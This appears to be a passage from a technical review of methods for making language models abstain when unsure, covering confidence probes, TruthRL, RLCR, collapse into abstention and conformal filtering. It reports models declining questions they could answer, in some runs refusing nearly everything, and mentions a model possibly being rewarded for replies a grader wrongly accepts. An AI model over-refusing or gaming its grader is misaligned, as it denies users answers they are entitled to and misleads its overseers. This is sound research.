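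Training on about 1,000 graded examples beat the untrained methods and worked nearly as well as training on 20,000. Adding a penalty for departing from the model's original predictions cut the average calibration error from 0.299 to 0.108 but raised AUROC only from 0.702 to 0.716. The training produces a confidence estimate and leaves the answers unchanged, so a system still needs a rule for withholding doubtful answers.

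To find out what the model had learned, the researchers replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect ones but kept the original grades, so a model could predict the grades only from the questions. The model trained on this data did about as well as the probe, but much worse than a model trained on the real answers. It had evidently learned a good deal about which questions are hard, and the real answers provided further useful information. Mistral 7B also predicted LLaMA-2 7B's errors better than LLaMA-2 7B predicted its own. That fits the later finding by Ashuach and colleagues that a model has only a small advantage in predicting its own errors.

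Other methods don't use an answer key. In a variant of R-Tuning, Zhang's team sampled ten answers to each question and labelled the half with the most varied answers "unsure". For LLaMA-13B, this raised average precision on unfamiliar factual subjects from 77.3 to 80.9. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals*, used the model's internal confidence and reported improvements on both familiar and new datasets. Like semantic entropy, such labels miss mistakes that the model makes consistently.

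### What the model may learn instead

Abstention labels partly reflect how hard a question looks. Zhang's team measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text poorly. On multiple-choice exam questions, LLaMA-13B's perplexity averaged 22 for those labelled certain and 81 for those labelled uncertain. GPT-3.5 also gave more varied answers to the uncertain group. A model could therefore fit many of the labels by expressing uncertainty about questions with unusual wording or obscure topics, even when it could answer them correctly.

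Labels from another model make over-abstention worse. When Cheng's team trained Llama-2-7b-chat, the share of known questions it declined rose from 43% to 61% with labels made for a Mistral model and to 81% with labels made for a Baichuan model. Those datasets also contained many "I don't know" examples, so the mismatch may not explain the whole increase.

Evidence is mixed on whether this training transfers. Zhang and colleagues describe declining as a general skill that carries over to new tasks, whereas *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) reports that supervised fine-tuning for honesty often generalised poorly. The labelling rule may explain some of the disagreement. Yang's team asked their models about scientific papers from 2023, which were too recent for the models to know. The model trained with the 10% cut-off declined only 34% of these questions, while the one trained on one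 example per sample declined 86%. On a new set of ordinary questions, the more cautious model also declined more of those the original model had answered correctly (24%).

Familiar subjects can still mislead a model trained to admit ignorance. After GeoDe training, Qwen3 declined 94.5% of questions about invented entities but only 67.6% of questions with false premises, which usually involve real things. An's team suggest that familiar names make the model overconfident. Recognising a name can similarly keep Claude 3.5 Haiku from declining to answer.

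The labels also describe the model as it was before training, so they can go out of date. Kapoor's team point out that a single model trained both to answer and to judge its answers would need new grades as it changed. Adding documents to the prompt also changes which questions the model can answer, so *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) bases its training targets on what the model knows with retrieved text available. Reinforcement learning avoids some of this problem because it grades new replies throughout training.

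### Does teaching new facts cause hallucination?

Ordinary fine-tuning data contains facts that the model doesn't know, and training on them rewards it for stating things it has no basis for. Gekhman and colleagues, who found that such training can make a model worse at questions it could already answer, also measured the size of the effect. They varied the share of unknown facts in PaLM 2-S's training data and recorded how many facts of each kind it had learned after every pass. Test accuracy, in per cent, closely followed the formula

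36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where K and U are the known and unknown facts the model had learned, each as a share of the training set. The formula predicts an accuracy of 44% after the model has learned a set made up entirely of known facts, and 29% after a set of unknown ones. The harm also spread to kinds of question that were not in the training data.

The damage came mainly from long training. When the team stopped training as accuracy on separate questions peaked, usually after five to ten passes, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference. After 50 passes on unknown facts alone, the model correctly answered only 56% of the questions it had always got right before training.

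Replacing the answers the model didn't know with "I don't know" in the training data prevented most of this harm. With equal numbers of known and unknown facts, ordinary training that was stopped early gave 43% right answers and 57% wrong ones. With the relabelled data, the model got about 36% right and 22% wrong, and abstained on the rest. The second result is better if a wrong answer loses more than about a fifth of the credit a right answer earns. With longer training, the model's accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 61.8%.

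Yang's experiment supports the same conclusion. Yang's team had a model generate 1,000 questions it could already answer, then fine-tuned it on trivia answers, about a quarter of which it was unlikely to know. Its accuracy on the 1,000 questions fell from 100% to 88%. When the training data instead gave "I don't know" in place of the answers it was unlikely to know, accuracy fell only to about 96%. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a possible mechanism, drawn from other research, in which newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

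Simply leaving unknown facts out of the training data has had less consistent results. In *What Models Know, How Well They Know It*, this lowered Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 31.0% to 29.5% on general questions and from 20.4% to 17.2% on medical ones, but raised it from 62.7% to 63.9% on science. Training lasted only three passes through the data, so the model may have had little time to memorise the unknown facts. Removing them also left much less to train on, since the model had failed all five attempts at 67% of the medical questions.

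Partly known facts are harder to handle. Gekhman's team got the best accuracy by training on facts that the model's greedy answers got right only some of the time. Accuracy on other partly known questions was 70%, compared with 60% after training on facts the model always got right. GeoDe discards many uncertain cases because they make poor abstention labels, so it may also discard examples that would help the model answer. Weighted training keeps these examples and uses the right answer as the target, but gives them less influence on the model's weights.

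## Can reinforcement learning reward honest uncertainty?

In reinforcement learning on maths, coding and factual questions, developers usually give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so the model gets the most reward by never abstaining. Never abstaining also gets the highest score on most benchmarks. Developers can change this by giving wrong answers a lower reward than abstentions. They can also have the model state its confidence in every answer and reward it for stating that confidence accurately.

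### What training for reasoning does to abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues used AbstentionBench to compare two reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, with the ordinary chat models they were built from. They compared DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5 32B. The reasoning models gave more right answers to answerable questions, but their abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions they declined to answer, was 24% lower on average. It was also lower on maths and science problems with essential details removed, where the models often invented the missing details.

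When s1.1 was allowed to reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, its accuracy rose but its abstention recall stayed level or fell. The written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem is unsolvable but still fail to abstain.

These two pairs are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, because both reasoning models learned by imitating other models' reasoning. Tülu 3, an open model, gives more direct evidence because its developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Its abstention recall mostly rose during supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, then fell in the last stage, which used reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

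Newer models still have trouble abstaining when a question is flawed. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on parts of AbstentionBench. The models abstained on 83–100% of questions with no known answer, but on only 62–68% of maths problems with missing details and 56–67% of questions with false premises.

### Three outcomes instead of two

TruthRL separates abstentions from errors by giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, a different team from the one behind SimpleQA, combined this reward with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. For each question, training goes through four steps:

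1. The model writes a group of replies.
2. A grader gives each reply a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the reply's advantage.
4. The algorithm changes the weights to make replies with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. It limits the size of each change and adds a penalty for moving away from the original model.

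Suppose a group of eight replies contains two right answers, three wrong answers and three abstentions. The table compares TruthRL's reward with one that gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else.

| Reply | Advantage, two-way reward | Advantage, three-way reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.73 | +1.44 |
| Abstention | −0.58 | +0.16 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −1.12 |

The two-way reward discourages abstentions as much as errors. The three-way reward slightly encourages abstentions here because the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. With three right answers and two wrong ones, the advantage of abstaining would be −0.16. An attempt with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average and an abstention earns 0, so the three-way reward favours attempting an answer only when p is above 50%.

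Wei's team trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows the average results for Llama 3.1 8B when the prompt included retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Two-way reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

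The model trained with the two-way reward gave the most right answers and almost never abstained. The model trained with the three-way reward gave 7.8 percentage points fewer right answers but 28.9 points fewer wrong ones, so it is the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.27 of the credit for a right one. But only 70% of the answers it gave were right, so a user who needs 75% would do better with a model that always abstains.

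The team also varied the reward for abstaining, which changes the implied threshold. These results are for CRAG alone.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right − wrong | Right − 3 × wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | +30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | +37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | +34.7 | +3.1 |

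Wei and colleagues concluded that a reward of 0 works best, but they judged by right answers minus wrong ones, the score that corresponds to a 50% threshold. The model trained with +0.5 does best on the score for a 75% threshold, shown in the last column. Each training run therefore suits one tolerance for error, and changing that tolerance means retraining, which may have little effect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that retraining TruthRL with different abstention rewards barely changed its coverage, although coverage falls from 85% to 66% in the table above.

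Adding labels for what the model knew before training to the three-way reward lowered the average of right minus wrong answers from 25.6 to 23.2. With these labels, abstaining earned 1 on any question that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. The researchers think the labels went out of date as the model learned, a problem that labels for supervised fine-tuning also have.

### When a model stops answering

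If the model abstains in all eight replies to a question, the replies all earn the same reward. Every advantage is then zero, so the group does not train the model to start answering again, even if it would have been right.

In TIAR, Pan and colleagues add 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of every abstention, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers in the group that were right. In the example with two right and three wrong answers, p̂ is 0.4, so the advantage of abstaining rises from 0.16 to 0.36. With three right and two wrong, it falls from −0.16 to −0.36. The adjustment therefore strengthens TruthRL's existing incentives without moving the 50% threshold. It does nothing for a group made up entirely of abstentions, because p̂ is undefined without an attempt.

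TIAR's gains were small. With Llama 3.1 8B, it had a higher abstention F-score than TruthRL on 17 of AbstentionBench's 31 datasets and subsets. The paper reports the best F-scores for TIAR in five of six categories, but that count combines results from two models and includes two ties. Each result also comes from a single training run on 656 questions.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why a model can drift into abstaining on everything. They write the probability of answering a question as

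s = 1/(1 + e^(−v)),

where v is a number that training adjusts. If a wrong answer costs L, the reward pushes v with a force of

s(1 − s) × [p − (1 − p)L].

The penalty for moving away from the original model pulls v back towards its starting value v₀ with a force proportional to s(1 − s) × (v − v₀). Both forces contain the factor s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. The penalty's pull therefore fades just when it is needed to keep the model close to its original behaviour.

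On its own, this would make the model decline only the questions it should decline. But the model also learns to decline easy questions, because the same weights set v for every question. If answering everything would lose points on average, the hard questions lower v for all of them. Che's team prove that a model with a separate v for each question would not collapse in this way. The collapse is easy to miss during training because the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, which looks like progress.

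The researchers tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard questions. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run, they removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 100%. A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering almost all questions within ten steps, and its median took about 6,000 steps to recover to 100%, though they trained this model only once.

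Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel the penalty the developer chose. Suppose seven of eight replies are abstentions and one is wrong. The wrong reply's advantage is −√7 (about −2.65) whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because a larger penalty increases the standard deviation in proportion. A lone right answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65. Once answers become this rare, every penalty has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the threshold moves to 50%. Some training systems discard groups in which all rewards are equal and draw new ones. Che's team prove that this doesn't help, since the expected update from the reward stays the same for a given number of generated replies.

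TruthRL probably avoided collapsing into abstention because answering everything did not lose points on average. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents got 48.8% of CRAG's test questions right and 43.5% wrong. When Wei's team replaced the grading model with stricter, fixed rules, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got practically none right. Che's theory would explain this if the rules rejected many right answers because of unexpected wording, since attempts would then seem to lose points on average.

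Che and colleagues recommend removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the system withholds low-confidence answers only after deployment.

### Rewarding an accurate confidence

RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) trains a model to do this. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models at MIT write out their reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

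c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

As with the Brier score alone, the model does best by stating the true probability, p, that its answer is right. Its average reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Toledo District, and its answer has a 70% chance of being right if it says Punta Gorda and a 30% chance if it says Belmopan. If it states these probabilities honestly, its average reward is 0.49 for Punta Gorda and 0.09 for Belmopan. Claiming 100% confidence in Punta Gorda would lower the average reward for that answer to 0.40.

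Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, an answer given with an honest 70% confidence would receive an average penalty of 0.21, while an absurd answer given with 0% confidence would receive none. When Damani's team trained a model this way, its accuracy fell to zero.

The logarithmic score is also proper, but it can lead to the same trick even with the reward for correctness. The expected reward for an honest confidence becomes

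p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

This is negative whenever p is above zero but below about 65%. A model with a 50% chance of being right would lose 0.19 on average by answering honestly, so it would score higher by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Increasing the reward for correctness lowers the 65% figure but never removes the problem, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. The Brier penalty can't exceed 1, so a reward of 1 for correctness is enough to offset it.

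Damani's team demonstrated this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from five options, predicted the next draw and stated a confidence. Training with the logarithmic score led it to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time, so it was perfectly calibrated but had no correct answers. Training with the Brier score gave 34% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. Training with the logarithmic score did not produce this behaviour in ordinary question answering. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, it gave 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07.

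For the main experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. In two-thirds of these, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer the question. They tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
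| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained for correctness alone almost always stated close to 100% confidence, so its confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. RLCR corrected most of this overconfidence but lowered accuracy by about one point. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model without the analysis had an ECE of 0.09.

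The team also trained a model with 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. When they made it answer every question and state its confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.31. Learning to judge whether its chance of being right was above 50% had taught it little about how to estimate that chance.

RLCR gives the model little incentive to improve on very hard questions. The best expected reward, p², hardly changes when p is close to zero, so raising the chance of a correct answer from 1% to 2% adds little reward. Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier score, and used a weight of 2 in their experiments. On the mixture of questions that had caused collapse, this reward raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 43% to 69% and its coverage from 47% to about 80%. Their system read the confidence from the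 model's activations with a linear probe, so the result doesn't show that the model could have put its confidence into words.

### One threshold or many

Users differ in how many errors they can tolerate, and a fixed three-way reward suits only one level of tolerance. In the method Wu and colleagues call behaviorally calibrated reinforcement learning, the user specifies a threshold t. As Pan and colleagues describe it, the method keeps the rewards of 1 and −1 for right and wrong answers but gives 2t − 1 for abstaining. An answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so answering earns more than abstaining exactly when p is greater than t.

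This reward is closely related to RLCR's. Suppose a model with confidence q answers at every threshold below q and abstains at every threshold above it. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its reward is

q(2c − 1) + (q − q²) = 2qc − q²,

which equals c − (q − c)² because c is either 0 or 1. Training across evenly spread thresholds thus sets the same goal as training for an accurate confidence. The difference is that the model has to apply the threshold itself.

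Models may not learn to follow a stated threshold. In an experiment Moon cites, reinforcement learning with the threshold in the prompt did not make a model's decisions depend on it. Moon also summarises work on "reinforced hesitation" by Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), who penalised wrong answers by different amounts. A single model given the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly to it. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better at high penalties than a filter with an external threshold.

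Terven and colleagues found no consistent gains from four versions of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B, including two that trained the model on each question at three thresholds. Each run used only 504 questions, so longer training might have given a different result.

### How well the gains carry over

Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and questions with short answers. TruthRL's benefit was smaller in a larger model. With Llama 3.3 70B, wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0% on average, while right answers stayed at about 51%. With Llama 3.1 8B, wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8%. The larger model made fewer errors to begin with, but training also removed a smaller proportion of them, about a quarter compared with about two-thirds.

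Some methods transferred to new subjects better than others. Training Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG with TruthRL cut its wrong answers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 16.3% to 12.7% and slightly raised its accuracy. R-Tuning made the same model abstain on 91% of the GSM8K problems. RLCR's confidence was much less accurate outside its training subject, with an average ECE of 0.21 compared with 0.03 on HotpotQA. The confidences it gave to contradictory answers also sometimes added up to more than 100%. With a newer model, Qwen3-8B, RLCR reduced the ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.34 to 0.23.

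Before RLCR training on maths, Damani's team fine-tuned one model on 500 examples of analysing uncertainty. This raised its AUROC on maths from 0.67 to 0.78 but reduced its accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often worked out the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the space for the final answer. Adding a one-line warning against this to the prompt raised accuracy on those subjects to 49.8%.

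The grader can limit what a model learns, because the model is rewarded for any reply the grader wrongly accepts. Pan's team used the same 8-billion-parameter model to grade replies during training and in the final test, so a model that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would also have scored well in the test. TruthRL's results are less vulnerable to this problem. Three different grading models gave the trained model a right-minus-wrong score of 35.6 to 39.7 on CRAG, compared with 1.9 to 6.5 for the untrained model.

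A lower error rate also doesn't prove that a model has become better at recognising its limits. Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL with a semantic entropy filter on the original models, setting the filter to answer the same share of questions. Across three models and three datasets, the original model was wrong on 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined and 84.6% of those the filter declined. TruthRL still made fewer errors, because training had improved its answers.

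## Can a separate check decide which answers to release?

Instead of training a model to abstain, a developer can leave it to answer everything and add a check that decides which answers users see. Zhang and colleagues found that a semantic entropy filter declined questions about as accurately as TruthRL did, so the idea is at least plausible. Such a system usually works in four steps:

1. The model answers every question.
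2. A scorer rates each answer, using P(True), semantic entropy or a probe, for example.
3. A formula fitted to questions with known answers converts the rating into a probability of being right.
4. The system releases the answer if that probability is above the threshold t, and otherwise replies "I don't know".

### Turning a score into a probability

The third step is called recalibration. Logistic recalibration, also known as Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

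probability = 1/(1 + e^−(a × z + b)).

Terven and colleagues used this method with P(True). Their z was the network's score for the word "True" minus its score for "False", before conversion to probabilities. Fitting finds the a and b that make the known results, right or wrong, most probable. If, for example, a = 0.4 and b = −0.5, a raw confidence of 99% becomes 79% and 90% becomes 59%, so a system with a 75% threshold would release the first answer and withhold the second. Temperature correction on two options is the special case where b is zero. Including b helps when a model is biased towards "True" whatever the answer.

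Isotonic recalibration assumes only that the probability of being right never falls as the score rises. It sorts the graded answers by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the higher-scoring group is less accurate. If four groups of 100 answers, from lowest to highest score, have 30, 55, 50 and 85 right, the method merges the middle two and assigns probabilities of 30%, 52.5%, 52.5% and 85%. The resulting step function can fit shapes that a logistic curve can't, but the method needs more data. For example, if the five highest-scoring answers all happen to be right, it gives any later answer with a similar score a probability of 100%.

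Neither method can reverse the order of two answers, so a better ranking requires a better score.

### Training a selector or training the model

Terven and colleagues compared improving the score used to select answers with training the model that writes them, starting from Qwen3-14B in both cases. To build the selector, they had the original model write four answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions, then trained a LoRA adapter to predict from the question and answer whether each answer was correct. They recalibrated the selector on 500 other questions.

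For the second approach, the team used reinforcement learning to train the model to answer or say "IDK" at stated thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%. Four variants differed in how many replies the algorithm compared at once, whether the model practised each question at one threshold or all three, and whether the penalty matched the stated threshold. The team ran each variant and the selector with three random seeds, then tested them at thresholds of 65% and 85%, which the reinforcement learning had not used. The table shows results averaged over these two thresholds. Utility is scaled so that always abstaining scores 0.

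| Method | TriviaQA: utility | Coverage | Wrong among answered | NQ-Open: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 |
| Training: groups of four, one threshold | −0.009 | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.038 |
| Training: groups of eight, one threshold | −0.001 | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.036 |
| Training: groups of eight, three thresholds | +0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 |
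| The same, with a fixed penalty | −0.027 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.077 |
| P(True) filter, raw | −0.075 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.229 |
| P(True) filter, recalibrated | +0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector, recalibrated | +0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 |

Recalibration alone turned the P(True) filter from harmful to slightly useful on TriviaQA. The selector improved on the recalibrated filter by 0.018 points per question (99% interval 0.010 to 0.026), and its AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for P(True). The gain did not come simply from having more labels, because utility stayed at 0.024 when the team refit the P(True) curve on the same 8,000 graded answers.

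Nearly all of the selector's extra average coverage came from the 85% threshold, where it answered 20.9% of the questions with an error rate of 11.3%, while the filter released almost nothing. At the 65% threshold, both answered about 40% of the questions, but the selector cut the error rate from 23.0% to 16.2%.

The changes to reinforcement learning had different effects with different seeds. Matching the penalty to the stated threshold, for instance, raised utility by 0.051 and 0.075 with two seeds and lowered it by 0.019 with the third. One possible reason is that the algorithm compares each reply with the average of the others in its group. If every reply in a group is an answer, a higher threshold lowers all their rewards equally, so the comparison cancels the change. The selector had more questions to learn from, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning is the worse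 method in general. The selector's three runs took 1.9 hours in total, compared with 23.7 hours for the twelve reinforcement learning runs.

On NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, every method scored below a system that always abstains. The team had fitted the recalibration curves on TriviaQA and did not refit them for NQ-Open. At the 65% threshold, the P(True) filter released answers to 21.2% of the queries, and 63.2% of those answers were wrong, even though the filter had given each one a probability above 65%. The selector released answers to 14.7% of the queries, and 45.7% of those were wrong. Strict grading explains some of the shortfall. After the team corrected the grades that a person had reviewed, the selector's utility rose to −0.004, which is too close to zero to tell whether the selector helps or harms.

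### A guaranteed limit on wrong answers

Recalibration gives an estimate, which may be wrong. Conformal methods choose the threshold so that a limit on errors provably holds on average, even if the score is poor. They grew out of conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to any bounded loss that can't increase as a system becomes more cautious. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models, with a loss of 1 if the system releases a wrong answer and 0 if it abstains or is right.

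Suppose a developer has 500 calibration questions with known answers and wants the chance of releasing a wrong answer to a new question to be at most 10%. The rule is to use the loosest threshold for which

(wrong answers released + 1)/(500 + 1) ≤ 0.10.

With 49 wrong answers the left side is 50/501, or 9.98%, and with 50 it is 51/501, or 10.18%. The threshold may therefore let through at most 49 wrong answers.

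The extra 1 stands for the new question. If all 501 questions are shuffled together, the new one is equally likely to be any of them. If a threshold let through at most 50 errors among the 501, the chance that the new question was one of those errors would be at most 50/501. The developer doesn't yet know whether the model will get the new question wrong, so the rule counts it as an error, which allows at most 49 errors in the calibration set.

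This argument requires the new question to be exchangeable with the calibration questions, meaning that any ordering of the 501 was equally likely. The guarantee therefore does not cover Google queries if the filter was calibrated on trivia. The 10% is also an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that releases more errors. Stricter versions of the rule hold with a chosen probability, such as 95%, but usually abstain more often.

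Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method on Google's Gemini Pro with questions about when a person could have visited a place. They took the model's most probable answer, sampled ten others and asked the model how many agreed with it. With 3,200 calibration questions and a 10% limit, the system released wrong answers to 8.2% of questions and abstained on 11.7%. Scoring answers by the probability of their text instead gave a similar error rate, but the system abstained on 21.9% of questions because text probability is a poor guide for long answers. With only 15 calibration questions, the rule allows no errors, and the system abstained on about half the questions when it scored answers by agreement.

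The limit also applies to the error rate the grader measures. The team used the model itself to grade these long answers, after checking 100 of its grades by hand, and calculated that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured one.

### The error rate among released answers

The 49 errors were counted as a share of all 500 questions, including those the system declined, so a 10% limit on releasing a wrong answer does not mean that 90% of released answers are right.

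| Answers released | Wrong | Share of all questions | Share of released answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 49 | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 350 | 49 | 9.8% | 14.0% |
| 100 | 49 | 9.8% | 49.0% |

All three systems meet the limit, but almost half the answers the third one gives are wrong. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) points out that a system that always abstains also meets the limit.

Most users care about the last column, the selective risk, which is harder to guarantee. The conformal proof depends on the fact that a stricter threshold can never release more wrong answers. But a stricter threshold can raise the error rate among the answers that are released. If two of the ten most confident answers are wrong and the next ten are all right, releasing only the first ten instead of all twenty doubles the error rate from 10% to 20%.

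*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can make a published method, LEC, exceed its error limit. LEC picks the loosest threshold that meets the limit on calibration data with a small allowance. In a constructed case with 25 calibration questions and a 20% limit, the true error rate is 20.8%. The paper's own method uses separate labelled data to find a threshold with a proven safety margin, then loosens it slightly.

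The new method's proven guarantee greatly reduces the number of questions the models can answer. With a 20% error limit on closed-book TriviaQA, LEC let four Qwen models answer 35–64% of questions, and about 20% of the answers were wrong. The new method let them answer between 0.4% and 39%. It was more useful on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, where the models answered 61–78% of questions and got 8–9% of those wrong, far below the limit. Another method with a guarantee, Learn then Test, released more answers in 51 of 60 comparisons. LEC exceeded the limit by less than one percentage point in the constructed case, so a developer may reasonably prefer it where a slight breach would do little harm.

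Even a perfect filter has to abstain a certain amount. If a model is wrong on a share μ of questions and the limit on selective risk is α, the best possible filter removes only wrong answers and must remove at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of them, as a share of all questions. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) calculates this for models that pick out names in text. With a 10% limit, a model with an average error of 24% must abstain at least 15.6% of the time, and one with an average error of 42% at least 35.6%. Real filters need more, because they also discard right answers.

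An overall limit on the error rate can also hide poor results on hard questions. If half the questions are easy, with a 2% error rate, and half are hard, with an 18% error rate, the overall rate is 10%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) attributes this problem to using a single threshold for all questions, not to small samples. A developer who wants a limit to hold for medical questions has to calibrate on medical questions.

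Xu and colleagues start from coverage instead. The developer chooses what share of questions to answer, and the system releases that share of answers, beginning with the least uncertain. Conformal reasoning guarantees the coverage, and Bayes' rule then gives the accuracy of the released answers:

(share of right answers released × overall accuracy) ÷ coverage.

For model A's 90%-confidence answers, this gives (55/60) × 0.60 ÷ 0.70, the same 79% as before. The paper presents a lower bound of this form as a guarantee, but the bound assumes that the model's accuracy on new questions is exactly its accuracy on the calibration questions. With a small calibration set, the real figure could be lower.

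The method's geometric score includes how much the fact-storing layers change the activations, how far they rotate the final representation, and how closely that representation points in the direction typical of questions the model gets right. With Gemma 3 4B, the score had a higher AUROC than eight other methods on all six datasets. It scored 0.86 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 0.70 for the next best method, but its lead on CommonsenseQA was only 0.72 to 0.71. On average, 75.0% of released answers were right.

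The language model needs no retraining, but the team used 80% of each dataset's labelled questions to train the scorer. Most of the competing scores use no labels. Giving them the same final training step often made them worse, which suggests that the geometry contains extra information. However, the comparison did not include an ordinary linear probe trained on the same labels, so it is unclear how much the geometry adds to what a simpler probe would find.

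### Outside filtering compared with trained abstention

Zhang and colleagues also tested a two-stage method called TAPS. It first trains the model with the two-way reward, which treats abstentions as errors, and then fits a filter to the trained model. The next table gives the share of wrong answers among those released, averaged over three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. UCPO is another form of reinforcement learning with a reward for abstaining. Zhang and colleagues matched each filter's coverage to that of the trained model it was compared with, but coverage differs between rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

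| Trained method | Its own error rate | Original model with a probe | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

A probe on the original model was enough to beat R-Tuning and UCPO. TruthRL was harder to beat, but TAPS caught up by also improving the model's answers. Against three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, TAPS had a lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons and averaged 1.5 percentage points lower overall. That advantage came from Qwen3-8B, where TAPS was 5.1 points better, while it was 0.3 points worse on average with the other two models. These results suggest that TAPS matches TruthRL, and it also lets the developer change coverage afterwards.

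The strongest argument for an outside check is that it is adjustable. The same model can serve a trivia app and a pharmacy with different thresholds, but the coverage of a model trained to abstain is hard to change. A developer can add a filter to TruthRL, but the filter can only make it answer less, because the model produces no answer to recover when it abstains. At low coverage, this combination was sometimes better than TAPS. The work on reinforced hesitation also showed that filters are not always better at strict settings.

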